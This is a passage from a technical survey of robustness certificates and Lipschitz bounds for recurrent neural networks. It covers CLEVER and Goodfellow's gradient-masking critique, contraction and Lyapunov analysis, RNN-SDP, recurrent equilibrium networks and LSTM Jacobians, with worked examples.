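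However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists, and the maxima of a bounded quantity can also follow a Gumbel distribution if values near the top are extremely rare. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. With enough draws, the sampled maximum almost always equals the largest of these values, so no rescaling produces a spread-out limit. Sigmoid and tanh networks avoid this problem because their gradients vary smoothly, but it is still an assumption that their maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution and that 1,024 draws are enough to come close to it.

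Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. At the 5 percent level, the curve passed for at least 93 percent of images on every network, and for all of them on several. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested the curve on the same maxima they had used to fit it, which makes passing easier. A correctly calibrated test would reject about 5 percent of images even if the reverse Weibull were exactly right. More importantly, the test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, so a steep region that no sample hits affects neither the data nor the curve.

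Successful attacks are a better check, because a lower bound on the minimum distortion can't exceed the size of a successful attack on the same input. Any score that does is not a valid lower bound for that input. Weng and colleagues compared the two on the same images and target classes. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the $\ell_2$ size of the attack for 25 percent of images when the target was the least likely class, and for 15 percent when it was the second most likely. The excess was usually small, and on two other large classifiers it occurred for at most 4 percent of images. On one network for handwritten digits, though, the average score was 3.31 and the average attack size was 2.35.

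### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the score fails almost every time. Put the function

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

in front of an ordinary network, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up to a whole number. With $c = 255$, this is a staircase with 255 steps per unit, and it changes each pixel value by less than 1/255. The network behaves almost as before and is about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is zero with probability 1.

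CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, and a staircase isn't one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction $\rho$ of the step's width, its slope is $1/\rho$, which is also the new function's Lipschitz constant. For $\rho = 10^{-9}$ the constant is a billion, but with a single input coordinate, 512,000 random points have only about one chance in 2,000 of hitting any ramp. When they all miss, every sampled gradient is zero and the score rises to its cap $R$. With more coordinates, the ramps must be narrower to keep the chance of a hit this low, because a point on a ramp in any coordinate has a nonzero gradient, but they can be made arbitrarily narrow.

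The margin argument still holds here. Dividing the margin by the true Lipschitz constant gives a correct radius, though one too small to be useful. The false result comes entirely from the sampled estimate. Weng and colleagues suggest adding batches until the score stops changing, but in this example the score will usually be the same after 50 batches as after 500.

### Finite precision and saturated gates

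Goodfellow also argues more broadly that no program can meet CLEVER's Lipschitz condition unless its output is constant. Computers round every number to a fixed number of digits, so a program's output can change only in jumps, and a function that jumps is not Lipschitz.

In this general form, the objection would also rule out certificates with proved constants. It assumes the program accepts all real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Some pair of these has the steepest slope, so a finite constant exists, although it may be enormous. It is more useful to prove a constant $L$ for the exact function and allow for rounding separately. If the computed margin never differs from the exact one by more than $\eta$, a computed margin $m$ certifies a radius of $(m - 2\eta)/L$. With a margin of 1.4, a constant of 2 and an $\eta$ of 0.0001, the radius shrinks from 0.7 to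 0.6999. For a recurrent network, $\eta$ must cover rounding errors from early steps that pass through all later ones.

Saturated sigmoids are a more serious problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(17)$ rounds to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, returns zero, while the true slope is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. The rounding error is tiny, but samples from the flat part of a sigmoid don't show how steep it is elsewhere. Goodfellow cites a 2017 case in which saturated sigmoids interfered with attacks used to evaluate a defence. He classes all these cases as gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them.

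Sampled gradients can miss a gate's influence in the same way. In an LSTM, the forget gate contributes $c_{t-1}\,\sigma'(a)$ to the derivative of the cell state, where $a$ is the input to the gate's sigmoid. This term vanishes when the gate saturates at 1, but the total gradient can look normal because the old cell state still passes through at full strength. If another input in the ball closes the gate and $c_{t-1}$ is 5, the cell state loses 5. A check for suspiciously small gradients would miss this, and CLEVER has no built-in warning for it.

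### What the reply settles

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that they meant the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows that this processing includes a staircase function can use a substitute gradient. The program applies the staircase in the forward pass but computes gradients as if it were the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

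They tested this on 100 images with DenseNet-121, an image classifier. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with each colour channel cut from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Ordinary gradients through the 3-bit rounding would have been zero almost everywhere, making the network look falsely robust, and the substitute gradient removed this effect. Goodfellow had already conceded that the score could be reasonable if the user knew about the gradient masking and could remove it.

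Athalye, Carlini and Wagner devised the substitute gradient for attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that slightly inaccurate gradients still help to construct adversarial examples as long as the substitute resembles the real layer. An attacker can tolerate the inaccuracy because running the real network shows whether the attack worked. There is no such check for a Lipschitz constant, and substitute gradients belong to a different function from the network in use.

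If the staircase is known, we can prove a certified radius without using the staircase's gradient. Rounding up to multiples of $1/c$ moves each coordinate by less than $1/c$. If the network that takes the rounded input has a proved Lipschitz constant $L$ for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the certified radius is its margin divided by $L$, minus $1/c$.

The reply is less convincing on the narrow ramps and on saturation. A ramp function is differentiable almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros without an error, and the designer gets no sign that a substitute is needed. On saturation, Weng and colleagues point out that they take gradients of the scores before the final layer turns them into probabilities, which avoids saturation in that layer but not in gates inside the network. They also argue that random points are likely to escape a small region with masked gradients. This is plausible,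 but with the ramps the masked region fills most of the ball.

In finite precision, a function's outputs are rounded, so its slope measured between two nearby points is often either zero or enormous. Backpropagation avoids this by evaluating the formula for the derivative, and its result is usually close to the exact gradient at the point where it is evaluated.

The same paper extends the score to functions with second derivatives, which include networks of tanh and sigmoid units. Let $b$ be the dual norm of the gradient at $x_0$ and let $a$ now bound the curvature, that is, the norm of the matrix of second derivatives, throughout the ball. The margin then stays non-negative up to a distance of

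$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\,g(x_0)}}{a},$$

again capped at $R$. For the earlier example $g(x) = \tanh(10x) + 0.5$ at $x_0 = 0.5$, the curvature never exceeds 77. The formula gives a radius of about 0.20, compared with 0.15 from the steepest slope and a true distance of 0.55. Here the curvature bound comes from a calculation. Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling, so for a trained network their second score has the same weakness as the first.

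### CLEVER-RNN against attacks

Ko and colleagues call their recurrent version of the score CLEVER-RNN. Its assumption that the margin is Lipschitz holds here, since each network runs for a fixed number of steps. Summing each frame's largest gradient norm is also conservative, because the frames may not all reach their maxima in the same sequence. With the true maxima, the score would be a valid lower bound, though often a loose one.

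Ko and colleagues compared the estimates with attacks on 12 networks for handwritten digits. Both numbers are distances per frame, since they define the size of an attack as its largest change to any frame. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the average estimate was below the average attack size on every network. For $\ell_1$ perturbations, it was 3 to 13 percent below on the six networks with four time steps. The other six gave these averages:

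| Network | Time steps | Hidden units | CLEVER-RNN estimate | Attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 32 | 3.20 | 2.94 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 64 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 32 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 64 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 2.49 | 2.00 |

In five of these, the estimate exceeds the attack size. For the LSTM with seven steps, the estimate is smaller by 0.004. A weak attack can't explain the five cases, because it would make the attack sizes too large. The cap on the score can't explain them either, because it can only lower an estimate.

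The attack average could be lower even if every estimate is valid, because the attack may have failed on the most robust images and the average may omit them. If both averages cover the same images, some of the estimates must be too high. The table doesn't compare results image by image, so it is strong evidence of overestimation but not proof. Ko and colleagues state that CLEVER-RNN carries no guarantee, and their own certified bounds are far below the attack results on all 12 networks.

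### Why longer sequences are harder to sample

Longer sequences usually have more coordinates. A sequence of fifty frames with 100 numbers each has 5,000. In a 5,000-dimensional $\ell_2$ ball of radius $R$, a random point typically lies only about $R/71$ from the centre along any given direction. If the margin becomes steep only beyond a distance of $R/2$ in one particular direction, random points will practically never reach the steep region.

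The number of coordinates can't explain the pattern in the table, because Ko and colleagues cut the same 784-pixel images into more pieces. But the extra steps still make sampling harder, because a disturbance to an early state is multiplied by another factor at every step. The product is largest when all the factors are large at once, which may happen only in rare sequences.

Suppose that each step either passes a disturbance on at full strength or halves it, with equal probability and independently of the other steps. The slope from the starting state to the final one is largest when every step passes the disturbance on in full, which gives a slope of 1. With 14 steps, one random sequence in 16,384 does this, so a sample of 512,000 contains about 31 of them. With 50 steps, only about one in $10^{15}$ does. The best of 512,000 sequences then typically has nine halvings, giving a slope of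 1/512. Dividing the margin by this slope instead of 1 makes the radius 512 times too large.

Fitting a curve to the batch maxima doesn't reliably close this gap. The largest slope in a batch of 1,024 is typically 1/16,384, from a sequence with 36 full-strength steps, so the fit would have to extrapolate from slopes near that value to a slope of 1. An attacker can improve a sequence one frame at a time instead of drawing at random, so a sequence too rare to sample may still be easy to find.

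## How the constant changes with sequence length

In the halving example, every step multiplied a disturbance by 1 or by one half. In a trained recurrent network the multiplier is a matrix, the Jacobian of the step, which holds the derivative of each entry of the new state with respect to each entry of the old one. For the vanilla RNN, $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, the chain rule gives

$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = D_t U,$$

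where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, with entries $1 - h_{t,i}^2$. A change to frame $t$ enters the state through $D_t W$ and then goes through the Jacobian of every later step:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, D_t W.$$

For the last frame, only $D_T W$ remains. Gated networks follow the same rule, with more terms in each Jacobian.

The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and tanh slopes never exceed 1, so no Jacobian here has a norm above $\|U\|$. Let $v$ be the output layer's weights for the predicted class minus its weights for the rival. The margin is then $v \cdot h_T$ plus a fixed offset, and

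$$L_t = \|v\|\,\|W\|\,\|U\|^{T-t}$$

is a Lipschitz constant for frame $t$, whatever the other frames contain.

Pascanu and colleagues bound the same product to explain training gradients. They state their condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix, but their proof needs its norm. To see the difference, take

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight matrix's only eigenvalue is 0, and applying the matrix twice turns any vector into zero. However, if the inputs saturate the second unit and hold the first near 0, almost no disturbance gets through the second unit. Nothing then cancels the first unit's weight of 2 on itself, so a disturbance in the first unit doubles at every step.

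### Adding up the frames

If every frame may move by the same distance, the constants add up to a geometric series:

$$L_1 + \dots + L_T = \|v\|\,\|W\|\left(1 + \|U\| + \dots + \|U\|^{T-1}\right) = \|v\|\,\|W\|\,\frac{\|U\|^T - 1}{\|U\| - 1}.$$

These examples take $\|v\|\,\|W\| = 1$. When $\|U\| = 0.9$, the series sums to 6.5 at ten frames and never exceeds 10. When $\|U\| = 1$, the sum equals $T$, so it is 10 at ten frames and 100 at a hundred. When $\|U\| = 1.1$, it is 16 at ten frames and about 138,000 at a hundred.

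Limiting the joint $\ell_2$ norm of all the changes gives a smaller bound, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared per-step constants rather than the sum of the constants. For $\|U\| = 0.9$, a bound of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.81}$, about 2.3, holds for every sequence length.

Amini, Liu and Motee obtain a similar series without using derivatives in *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise* (2021). If $e_t$ is the distance between the clean and disturbed states, one step gives $e_t \le \|U\|\,e_{t-1} + \|W\|\,\|\delta_t\|$, and applying this repeatedly produces the powers of $\|U\|$. They study random noise that is independent from frame to frame, so the contributions from different frames partly cancel. For $\|U\| = 0.9$, their bound on the typical output error grows by a factor of at most 2.3 over many frames, while the norm bound allows a factor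 of up to 10 for an adversary who coordinates the frames.

### One constant for every length

For any fixed $T$, the sum above is finite, so a vanilla RNN has a finite global Lipschitz constant at each length, however large its weights. The bound gives a single constant valid at every length only if $\|U\| < 1$, in which case the sum stays below $\|v\|\,\|W\|/(1 - \|U\|)$.

The condition $\|U\| < 1$ makes the state update a contraction. If two copies of the network receive the same input, the distance between their states is multiplied by at most $\|U\|$ at each step, so the effects of earlier disturbances fade instead of building up. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) defines a stable recurrent network as one whose state update is a contraction.

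A network can be a contraction even when $\|U\|$ is above 1, if we measure distances between states differently. Let

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has a spectral norm of about 2.1. Now multiply changes to the second unit by 10 before taking the length. In this weighted norm, the matrix has norm 0.61. Tanh slopes still only shrink each entry, so the update is a contraction. In the ordinary norm a disturbance may grow at first, but after $t$ steps it is at most $10 \times 0.61^t$ times its original size. The frame constants therefore add up to at most $10/(1 - 0.61)$, about 26, times $\|v\|\,\|W\|$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, allow for this initial growth in their definition of a contracting model, which requires the distance between two runs to stay below $K\alpha^t$ times its starting value for some $K$ and some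 $\alpha < 1$. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives another example where weights of 1 and 10 on the squared changes reveal a contraction.

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks*, prove that a tanh network is incrementally stable whenever suitable weights exist for its units, and a standard solver can search for them. Their proof allows any slope between −1 and 1 for tanh. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, use the fact that the actual slope lies between 0 and 1, and their condition holds for strictly more matrices.

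Incremental stability, in the form D'Amico and his co-authors use, requires

$$\|h_T - h'_T\| \le \beta(\|h_0 - h'_0\|,\, T) + \gamma\Big(\max_t \|x_t - x'_t\|\Big)$$

for every pair of runs and every $T$. The term $\beta$ fades to zero as $T$ grows, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. If $\gamma(s)$ is a multiple of $s$, the multiplier is a per-frame Lipschitz constant for the state, valid at every length. But the definition also allows $\gamma(s) = \sqrt{s}$, which is infinitely steep at zero and supplies no such constant. A certificate can still use it. With equal starting states, $\|v\| = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, any change below 0.25 per frame is safe, because its square root is below 0.5.

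Contraction limits how long a network can remember its input. Miller and Hardt's bound implies that if $\|U\| = 0.9$, $\|W\| = 1$ and no frame is longer than 1, ignoring everything except the last 66 frames changes the state by at most 0.01. To test whether this hurts performance, they trained vanilla RNNs without constraints, then retrained them, cutting the singular values of $U$ to below 1 after each update. Performance hardly changed. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting words, went from 146.7 to 143.5, and the score for labelling words in flight queries stayed at 94.7. However, an unconstrained LSTM reached a perplexity of 95.7 on the same text. The vanilla networks may have made little use of long memory even without the constraint, so their results are weak evidence that contraction doesn't hurt performance.

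### Exploding gradients and chaos

Backpropagation multiplies the same Jacobians, and gradients explode when the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps the training updates small but does not bound the trained network's Lipschitz constant.

The maximum Lyapunov exponent measures the long-run growth of this product along one run of the network. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, define it as

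$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \log \|J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_2\|.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a tiny disturbance in the worst direction grows by about 10.5 percent per step, and by a factor of roughly 22,000 over a hundred steps. Chaos, in which nearby runs separate exponentially while the states stay bounded, requires a positive exponent. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that if a network has a chaotic attractor, the Jacobian product explodes for almost every run that converges to it.

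This rules out a single constant that holds at every length for the map from early states to late ones. It also rules one out for the map from frames to margin, unless the input weights or the output layer have no component along the growing directions. The constant is still finite at each fixed length. Tanh states lie between −1 and 1, so no unit can differ by more than 2 between two runs. The difference therefore grows exponentially only while it is small, but that is enough to make the Lipschitz constant very large.

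A negative Lyapunov exponent is not enough for a robustness certificate. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) extends the exponent to networks driven by input and reports that in the stable case the long-run activity doesn't depend on the starting state. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that the Jacobian product vanishes along any run that converges to a stable fixed point or cycle. Both results concern individual runs as $T$ goes to infinity, whereas a certificate has to cover every run that a perturbation could produce. Pascanu and colleagues describe a one-unit network with two stable fixed points. Nearly equal starting states on opposite sides of the boundary between the two basins of attraction end up far apart, so the gradient explodes near that boundary even without chaos.

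Memory also raises the constant. According to *Gradient Flossing* (2023), directions with Lyapunov exponents near zero can carry information across many steps, because disturbances along them neither grow much nor fade. An adversary's changes along these directions persist for the same reason.

### A network with one unit

The network

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

is small enough to work out completely. Let the two classes have scores $h_T$ and 0, so that the sign of $h_T$ decides and the margin of a positive decision is $h_T$ itself. With zero input, the state stays put wherever $h = \tanh(1.5h)$, which happens at 0 and at about ±0.859. Start the network at 0.859 and feed it zeros. The state never moves, and the margin is 0.859 at every length.

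How far can each frame move before the decision changes? The gradient at this input suggests a generous answer. The tanh slope is $1 - 0.859^2 \approx 0.263$, so a disturbance to the state shrinks by a factor of $1.5 \times 0.263 \approx 0.394$ per step. For long sequences, the slopes over all frames add up to

$$0.263\,(1 + 0.394 + 0.394^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.263}{1 - 0.394} \approx 0.434.$$

Dividing 0.859 by 0.434 gives a radius of about 1.98 per frame.

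The global constant suggests almost no robustness at all. Tanh slopes are at most 1, so each step multiplies a disturbance by at most 1.5, and the frame constants add up to

$$1 + 1.5 + \dots + 1.5^{T-1} = \frac{1.5^T - 1}{0.5}.$$

The Lipschitz bound is about 113 at $T = 10$ and 1.3 billion at $T = 50$. A better proof couldn't lower it, because some inputs attain it. If the first frame is −1.288 and the rest are zero, the first step takes the state to 0 and it stays there. Every tanh slope is then exactly 1, and the slopes with respect to the frames add up to the bound.

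We can also find the true answer. The new state increases with both the old state and the input, so the most damaging perturbation lowers every frame by the full amount $\varepsilon$. The state then follows $h \mapsto \tanh(1.5h - \varepsilon)$. For small $\varepsilon$ it settles at a slightly lower positive value. The last positive resting point disappears when the curve $\tanh(1.5h - \varepsilon)$ only just touches the line $h$, which means that its slope there is also 1:

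$$1.5\,(1 - h^2) = 1, \qquad h = \sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.577.$$

Solving $h = \tanh(1.5h - \varepsilon)$ for the shift gives $\varepsilon = 1.5 \times 0.577 - \operatorname{artanh}(0.577) \approx 0.866 - 0.658$, or about 0.2075. Any larger shift eventually makes the state negative. A shift of 0.25 flips the decision by step 16, while 0.21 takes roughly 80 steps. The radius of 1.98 was therefore more than nine times too large.

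A local constant does much better. Suppose each frame may move by at most 0.2. The lowest the state can go is the positive resting point of $\tanh(1.5h - 0.2)$, which is about 0.6487. Throughout the ball, then:

- The tanh slope is at most $1 - 0.6487^2 \approx 0.579$.
- Each step multiplies a disturbance by at most $1.5 \times 0.579 \approx 0.869$.
- The frame constants add up to at most $0.579/(1 - 0.869)$, which is 4.41 before rounding the inputs.

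The ratio $0.859/4.41$ is about 0.194, which lies inside the ball, so this radius is certified at every length.

| Method | Per-frame radius, $T=10$ | $T=50$ | Every length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | 0.284 | 0.213 | 0.2075 |
| Constant on the ball of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Global constant | 0.0076 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | none |
| Gradient at the original input | 1.98 (false) | 1.98 (false) | 1.98 (false) |

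At ten frames the ratio is 0.257, but the edge of the ball caps the radius at 0.2.

On a ball of 0.25 per frame, the network has no local constant that holds at every length, although it has one on a slightly smaller ball. On the larger ball, an adversary can lower the state to exactly 0 by step 16 and then leave the remaining frames at zero. At fifty frames, the slope with respect to frame 16 is then $1.5^{34}$, about 970,000, so the local constant is at least that large.

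The calculation also didn't need a Lipschitz constant, because showing that the state never falls below 0.6487 already proves that the decision is safe for every change up to 0.2.

Amini and colleagues remark that a recurrent network needn't be stable, since it usually runs for a finite number of steps. The Lipschitz constant does stay finite in that case, but with this network's global constant, fifty steps reduce the certified radius to less than a billionth.

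### RNN-SDP

In a larger network, the product of the steps' norms can be very loose, like the layer products described earlier. RNN-SDP, the method of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, avoids the product by treating all the steps together. It unrolls a vanilla RNN for $N$ steps and compares two runs. If $\Delta$ denotes the difference between the runs, a number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the final output when

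$$\|\Delta y_N\|^2 - L^2\,\|\Delta(\text{frames and starting state})\|^2 \le 0$$

for every pair of runs.

The hidden states link the two terms, and the method describes these links by inequalities. If the input to a tanh unit changes by $\Delta a$ and its output by $\Delta h$, the ratio $\Delta h/\Delta a$ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta a - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

Each unit has one such inequality at each step. We multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight and add them all to the left side of the condition above. This can't make the left side smaller for real pairs of runs. So if the new left side is never positive, even for combinations of differences that no real network could produce, the original condition holds.

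A single unit $h = \tanh(x)$ shows the mechanism. With $L = 1$ and a weight of 2, the enlarged expression is

$$(\Delta h)^2 - (\Delta x)^2 + 2\,\Delta h\,(\Delta x - \Delta h) = -(\Delta x - \Delta h)^2,$$

which is never positive. This proves that 1 is a Lipschitz constant of tanh.

In a full network, the enlarged expression is a quadratic form in all the differences. It is never positive if and only if its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the weights that allow the smallest $L^2$ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. Solvers return approximate answers, so a strict certificate also needs a margin for numerical error in the eigenvalue condition.

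Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 RNNs trained to predict the water levels in a simulated three-tank system from the inflows. To see how loose the proved constants were, they used gradient ascent from five random starts to search for pairs of inputs with a large output change relative to the input change. The largest ratio they found is a lower bound on the true constant. At sequence length 1, the proved constant was on average less than 1 percent above this bound. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30 percent.

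For comparison, 10 million random pairs consistently gave lower estimates than the search, and the gap grew with sequence length. For long sequences, the worst pairs the search found were identical until near the end, which independent noise on every frame almost never produces. Restricting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the proved constants by only 1.1 percent on average, probably because tanh is steepest in the middle of that range.

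All 100 networks were contractions, because the training loss penalised a spectral norm of $U$ above 1 and training stopped only once the norm was below 1. At a fixed length, the constant is finite for any $U$, as the geometric series shows. Contraction makes the constants level off as sequences get longer. Hamelbeck and Schiffer, however, present it as what guarantees a finite constant and makes the method applicable. The 30 percent gap is therefore a result about contracting networks and may be larger for others. No bounding method can help when the true global constant grows with sequence length, as it does in the one-unit network.

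### Errors in the starting state

For a vanilla RNN, a Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to the starting state is $\|v\|\,\|U\|^T$. If the network is a contraction, with $\|U\| < 1$, this constant shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. In the tank experiments, the proved constants were highest for the shortest sequences, then fell and levelled off by about the tenth step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the early peak to error in the starting state, which hasn't yet had time to fade.

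A certificate that assumes a perfect start would miss this peak, which is a serious omission for controllers that keep restarting their models.

If a network is not contracting, an error in its starting state may never fade. When all its inputs are zero, the one-unit network settles at 0.859 if it starts just above 0 and at −0.859 if it starts just below. This happens however small the difference between the two starting states is, and the effect of that difference grows with more frames.

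### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A designer can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network before training. Revay and colleagues do this with recurrent equilibrium networks, or RENs. At each step, a REN solves an equation in which the outputs of its nonlinear units may depend on one another, then uses the solution in a linear update of its state.

To guarantee contraction, they start from a matrix $X$ with no constraints and form $X^\top X$ plus a small multiple of the identity. The result is positive definite for every $X$, and they read the network's weights off its blocks in such a way that this property implies contraction. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust $X$ freely. A longer construction of the same kind also enforces a sensitivity limit $\gamma$ chosen in advance:

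$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|y_t - y'_t\|^2} \;\le\; \gamma\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|x_t - x'_t\|^2} \quad \text{for every } T.$$

This limit, the incremental $\ell_2$ gain, applies to two runs from the same starting state. If the starting states differ, the guarantee includes an extra term that depends on both states.

The gain bounds the joint change in the outputs across all steps, while a certificate for the final decision leaves the earlier decisions unprotected. Suppose a network makes a decision at every step, its gain is 2, and the perturbation has a joint $\ell_2$ length of 0.5. The joint $\ell_2$ change in the outputs is then at most 1. If flipping any single decision takes an output change of at least 0.5, each flip adds at least 0.25 to the squared joint change, so the perturbation can flip at most four decisions in the whole run.

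The gain is also never smaller than the Lipschitz constant of any single output, including the final one, since the change in each output is one term of the sum. Hamelbeck and Schiffer prefer to analyse the final output directly, arguing that a constant for the whole sequence can understate the sensitivity of early outputs. In their example, input changes of 4 and 3 produce output changes of 5 and 0, so the ratio for the whole sequence is 1, although the first output changed by 5/4 of its input change. But a Lipschitz constant must cover every pair of runs, including the pair that differs only in the first input, where the ratio is at least 5/4.

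The gain $\gamma$ alone is less useful for per-frame certificates, because the per-frame radius it gives shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ frames, even when $\gamma$ doesn't depend on $T$. If each frame changes by $\varepsilon$, the perturbation to the whole sequence has Euclidean norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. A per-frame radius that holds at every sequence length also requires the contraction rate.

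Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker mounted on its wing. They too used gradient ascent to search for pairs of inputs with a large gain. For the version in which the units don't depend on each other in a loop, they report:

| Guaranteed gain | Largest gain found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
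| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| no preset limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |

At a guaranteed gain of 10, the guarantee is at most 14 percent above the true gain. At 100, the gap between the guarantee and the gain found by the search is wider, either because the true gain is further below the guarantee or because the search missed the worst inputs. Lower sensitivity comes with lower accuracy, and the error in the first row is nearly double that in the last. The network in the last row is still contracting, and Revay and colleagues prove that every contracting REN has some finite gain, but they don't set its size in advance. On these data, RENs typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of a vanilla RNN.

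*LipSSM* (2026) applies a preset bound to stacks of state space models, which are recurrent networks built around a linear state update. Its construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any parameters. A search over inputs and parameters found values close to 1 but none above it, so the guarantee is nearly tight for the family as a whole, though a particular trained network may have a much smaller constant.

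## What gates and products do to the derivative of one step

In a vanilla RNN, the norm of the one-step Jacobian is at most $\|U\|$ at every state. An LSTM has no such fixed bound because it multiplies computed signals together, and the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which may be large.

### The product rule

Let $p$ and $q$ be functions with Lipschitz constants $L_p$ and $L_q$, and suppose their absolute values never exceed $M_p$ and $M_q$. Then

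$$p(x)q(x) - p(y)q(y) = p(x)\,[q(x) - q(y)] + q(y)\,[p(x) - p(y)],$$

so the product has the Lipschitz constant $M_p L_q + M_q L_p$. Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, prove this rule while analysing Mamba, a selective state space model. They point out that two Lipschitz factors alone don't guarantee a Lipschitz product.

The function $xy$ is the simplest example of a product that is not Lipschitz on the whole plane even though both its factors are. Each factor has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but moving $x$ by 1 changes the product by $|y|$, which can be arbitrarily large. If $|x|$ and $|y|$ are both at most $B$, the product has a Lipschitz constant of $2B$ for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

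A product of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz if both factors are bounded, but it can also be Lipschitz when one is not. The function $x\,\sigma(x)$, which Mamba uses as an activation, has an unbounded factor, but its slope never exceeds about 1.10 because the sigmoid flattens faster than $x$ grows. The product rule can also overestimate the steepest slope. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(x)$ it gives a bound of $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1/4 = 1.25$, while the steepest slope is about 0.60. The bound is too high because it multiplies each factor's largest size by the other's steepest slope, and these do not occur at the same $x$.

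An LSTM step contains three products. The factors in $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ all have entries between −1 and 1, but the cell state $c_{t-1}$ in $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ has no built-in limit.

### One LSTM step, path by path

Write $D(v)$ for the diagonal matrix with the vector $v$ on its diagonal. The old cell state $c_{t-1}$ and the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ affect the new cell state as follows:

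$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} &= D(f_t) \\
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} &= D\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)\,U_f + D\big(\tilde{c}_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)\,U_i + D\big(i_t \odot (1-\tilde{c}_t^2)\big)\,U_c
\end{aligned}
$$

The new hidden state depends on the new cell state and, through the output gate, directly on $h_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
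\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} &= D\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big)\,D(f_t) \\
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} &= D\big(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t)\big)\,U_o + D\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Livi (2025) derives the same blocks in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* to study how far back a network can learn. Replacing each $U$ in the formulas for $h_{t-1}$ with the matching $W$ gives the derivatives with respect to the frame $x_t$.

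Since a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4 and a tanh's slope at most 1, every path has a simple limit:

| Path | Factor | Upper limit of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Old cell state to new cell state | $f_t$ | 1 |
| Through the forget gate | $c_{t-1}\,f_t(1-f_t)$, times $U_f$ | $\lvert c_{t-1}\rvert/4$ |
| Through the input gate | $\tilde{c}_t\,i_t(1-i_t)$, times $U_i$ | 1/4 |
| Through the candidate | $i_t(1-\tilde{c}_t^2)$, times $U_c$ | 1 |
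| Through the output gate | $\tanh(c_t)\,o_t(1-o_t)$, times $U_o$ | 1/4 |

Only the forget-gate path has a factor that depends on the size of the old cell state. If a unit holds a value of 40 and its forget gate is half open, the factor is 10, so a small change to the gate makes a large difference to how much stored content the unit keeps.

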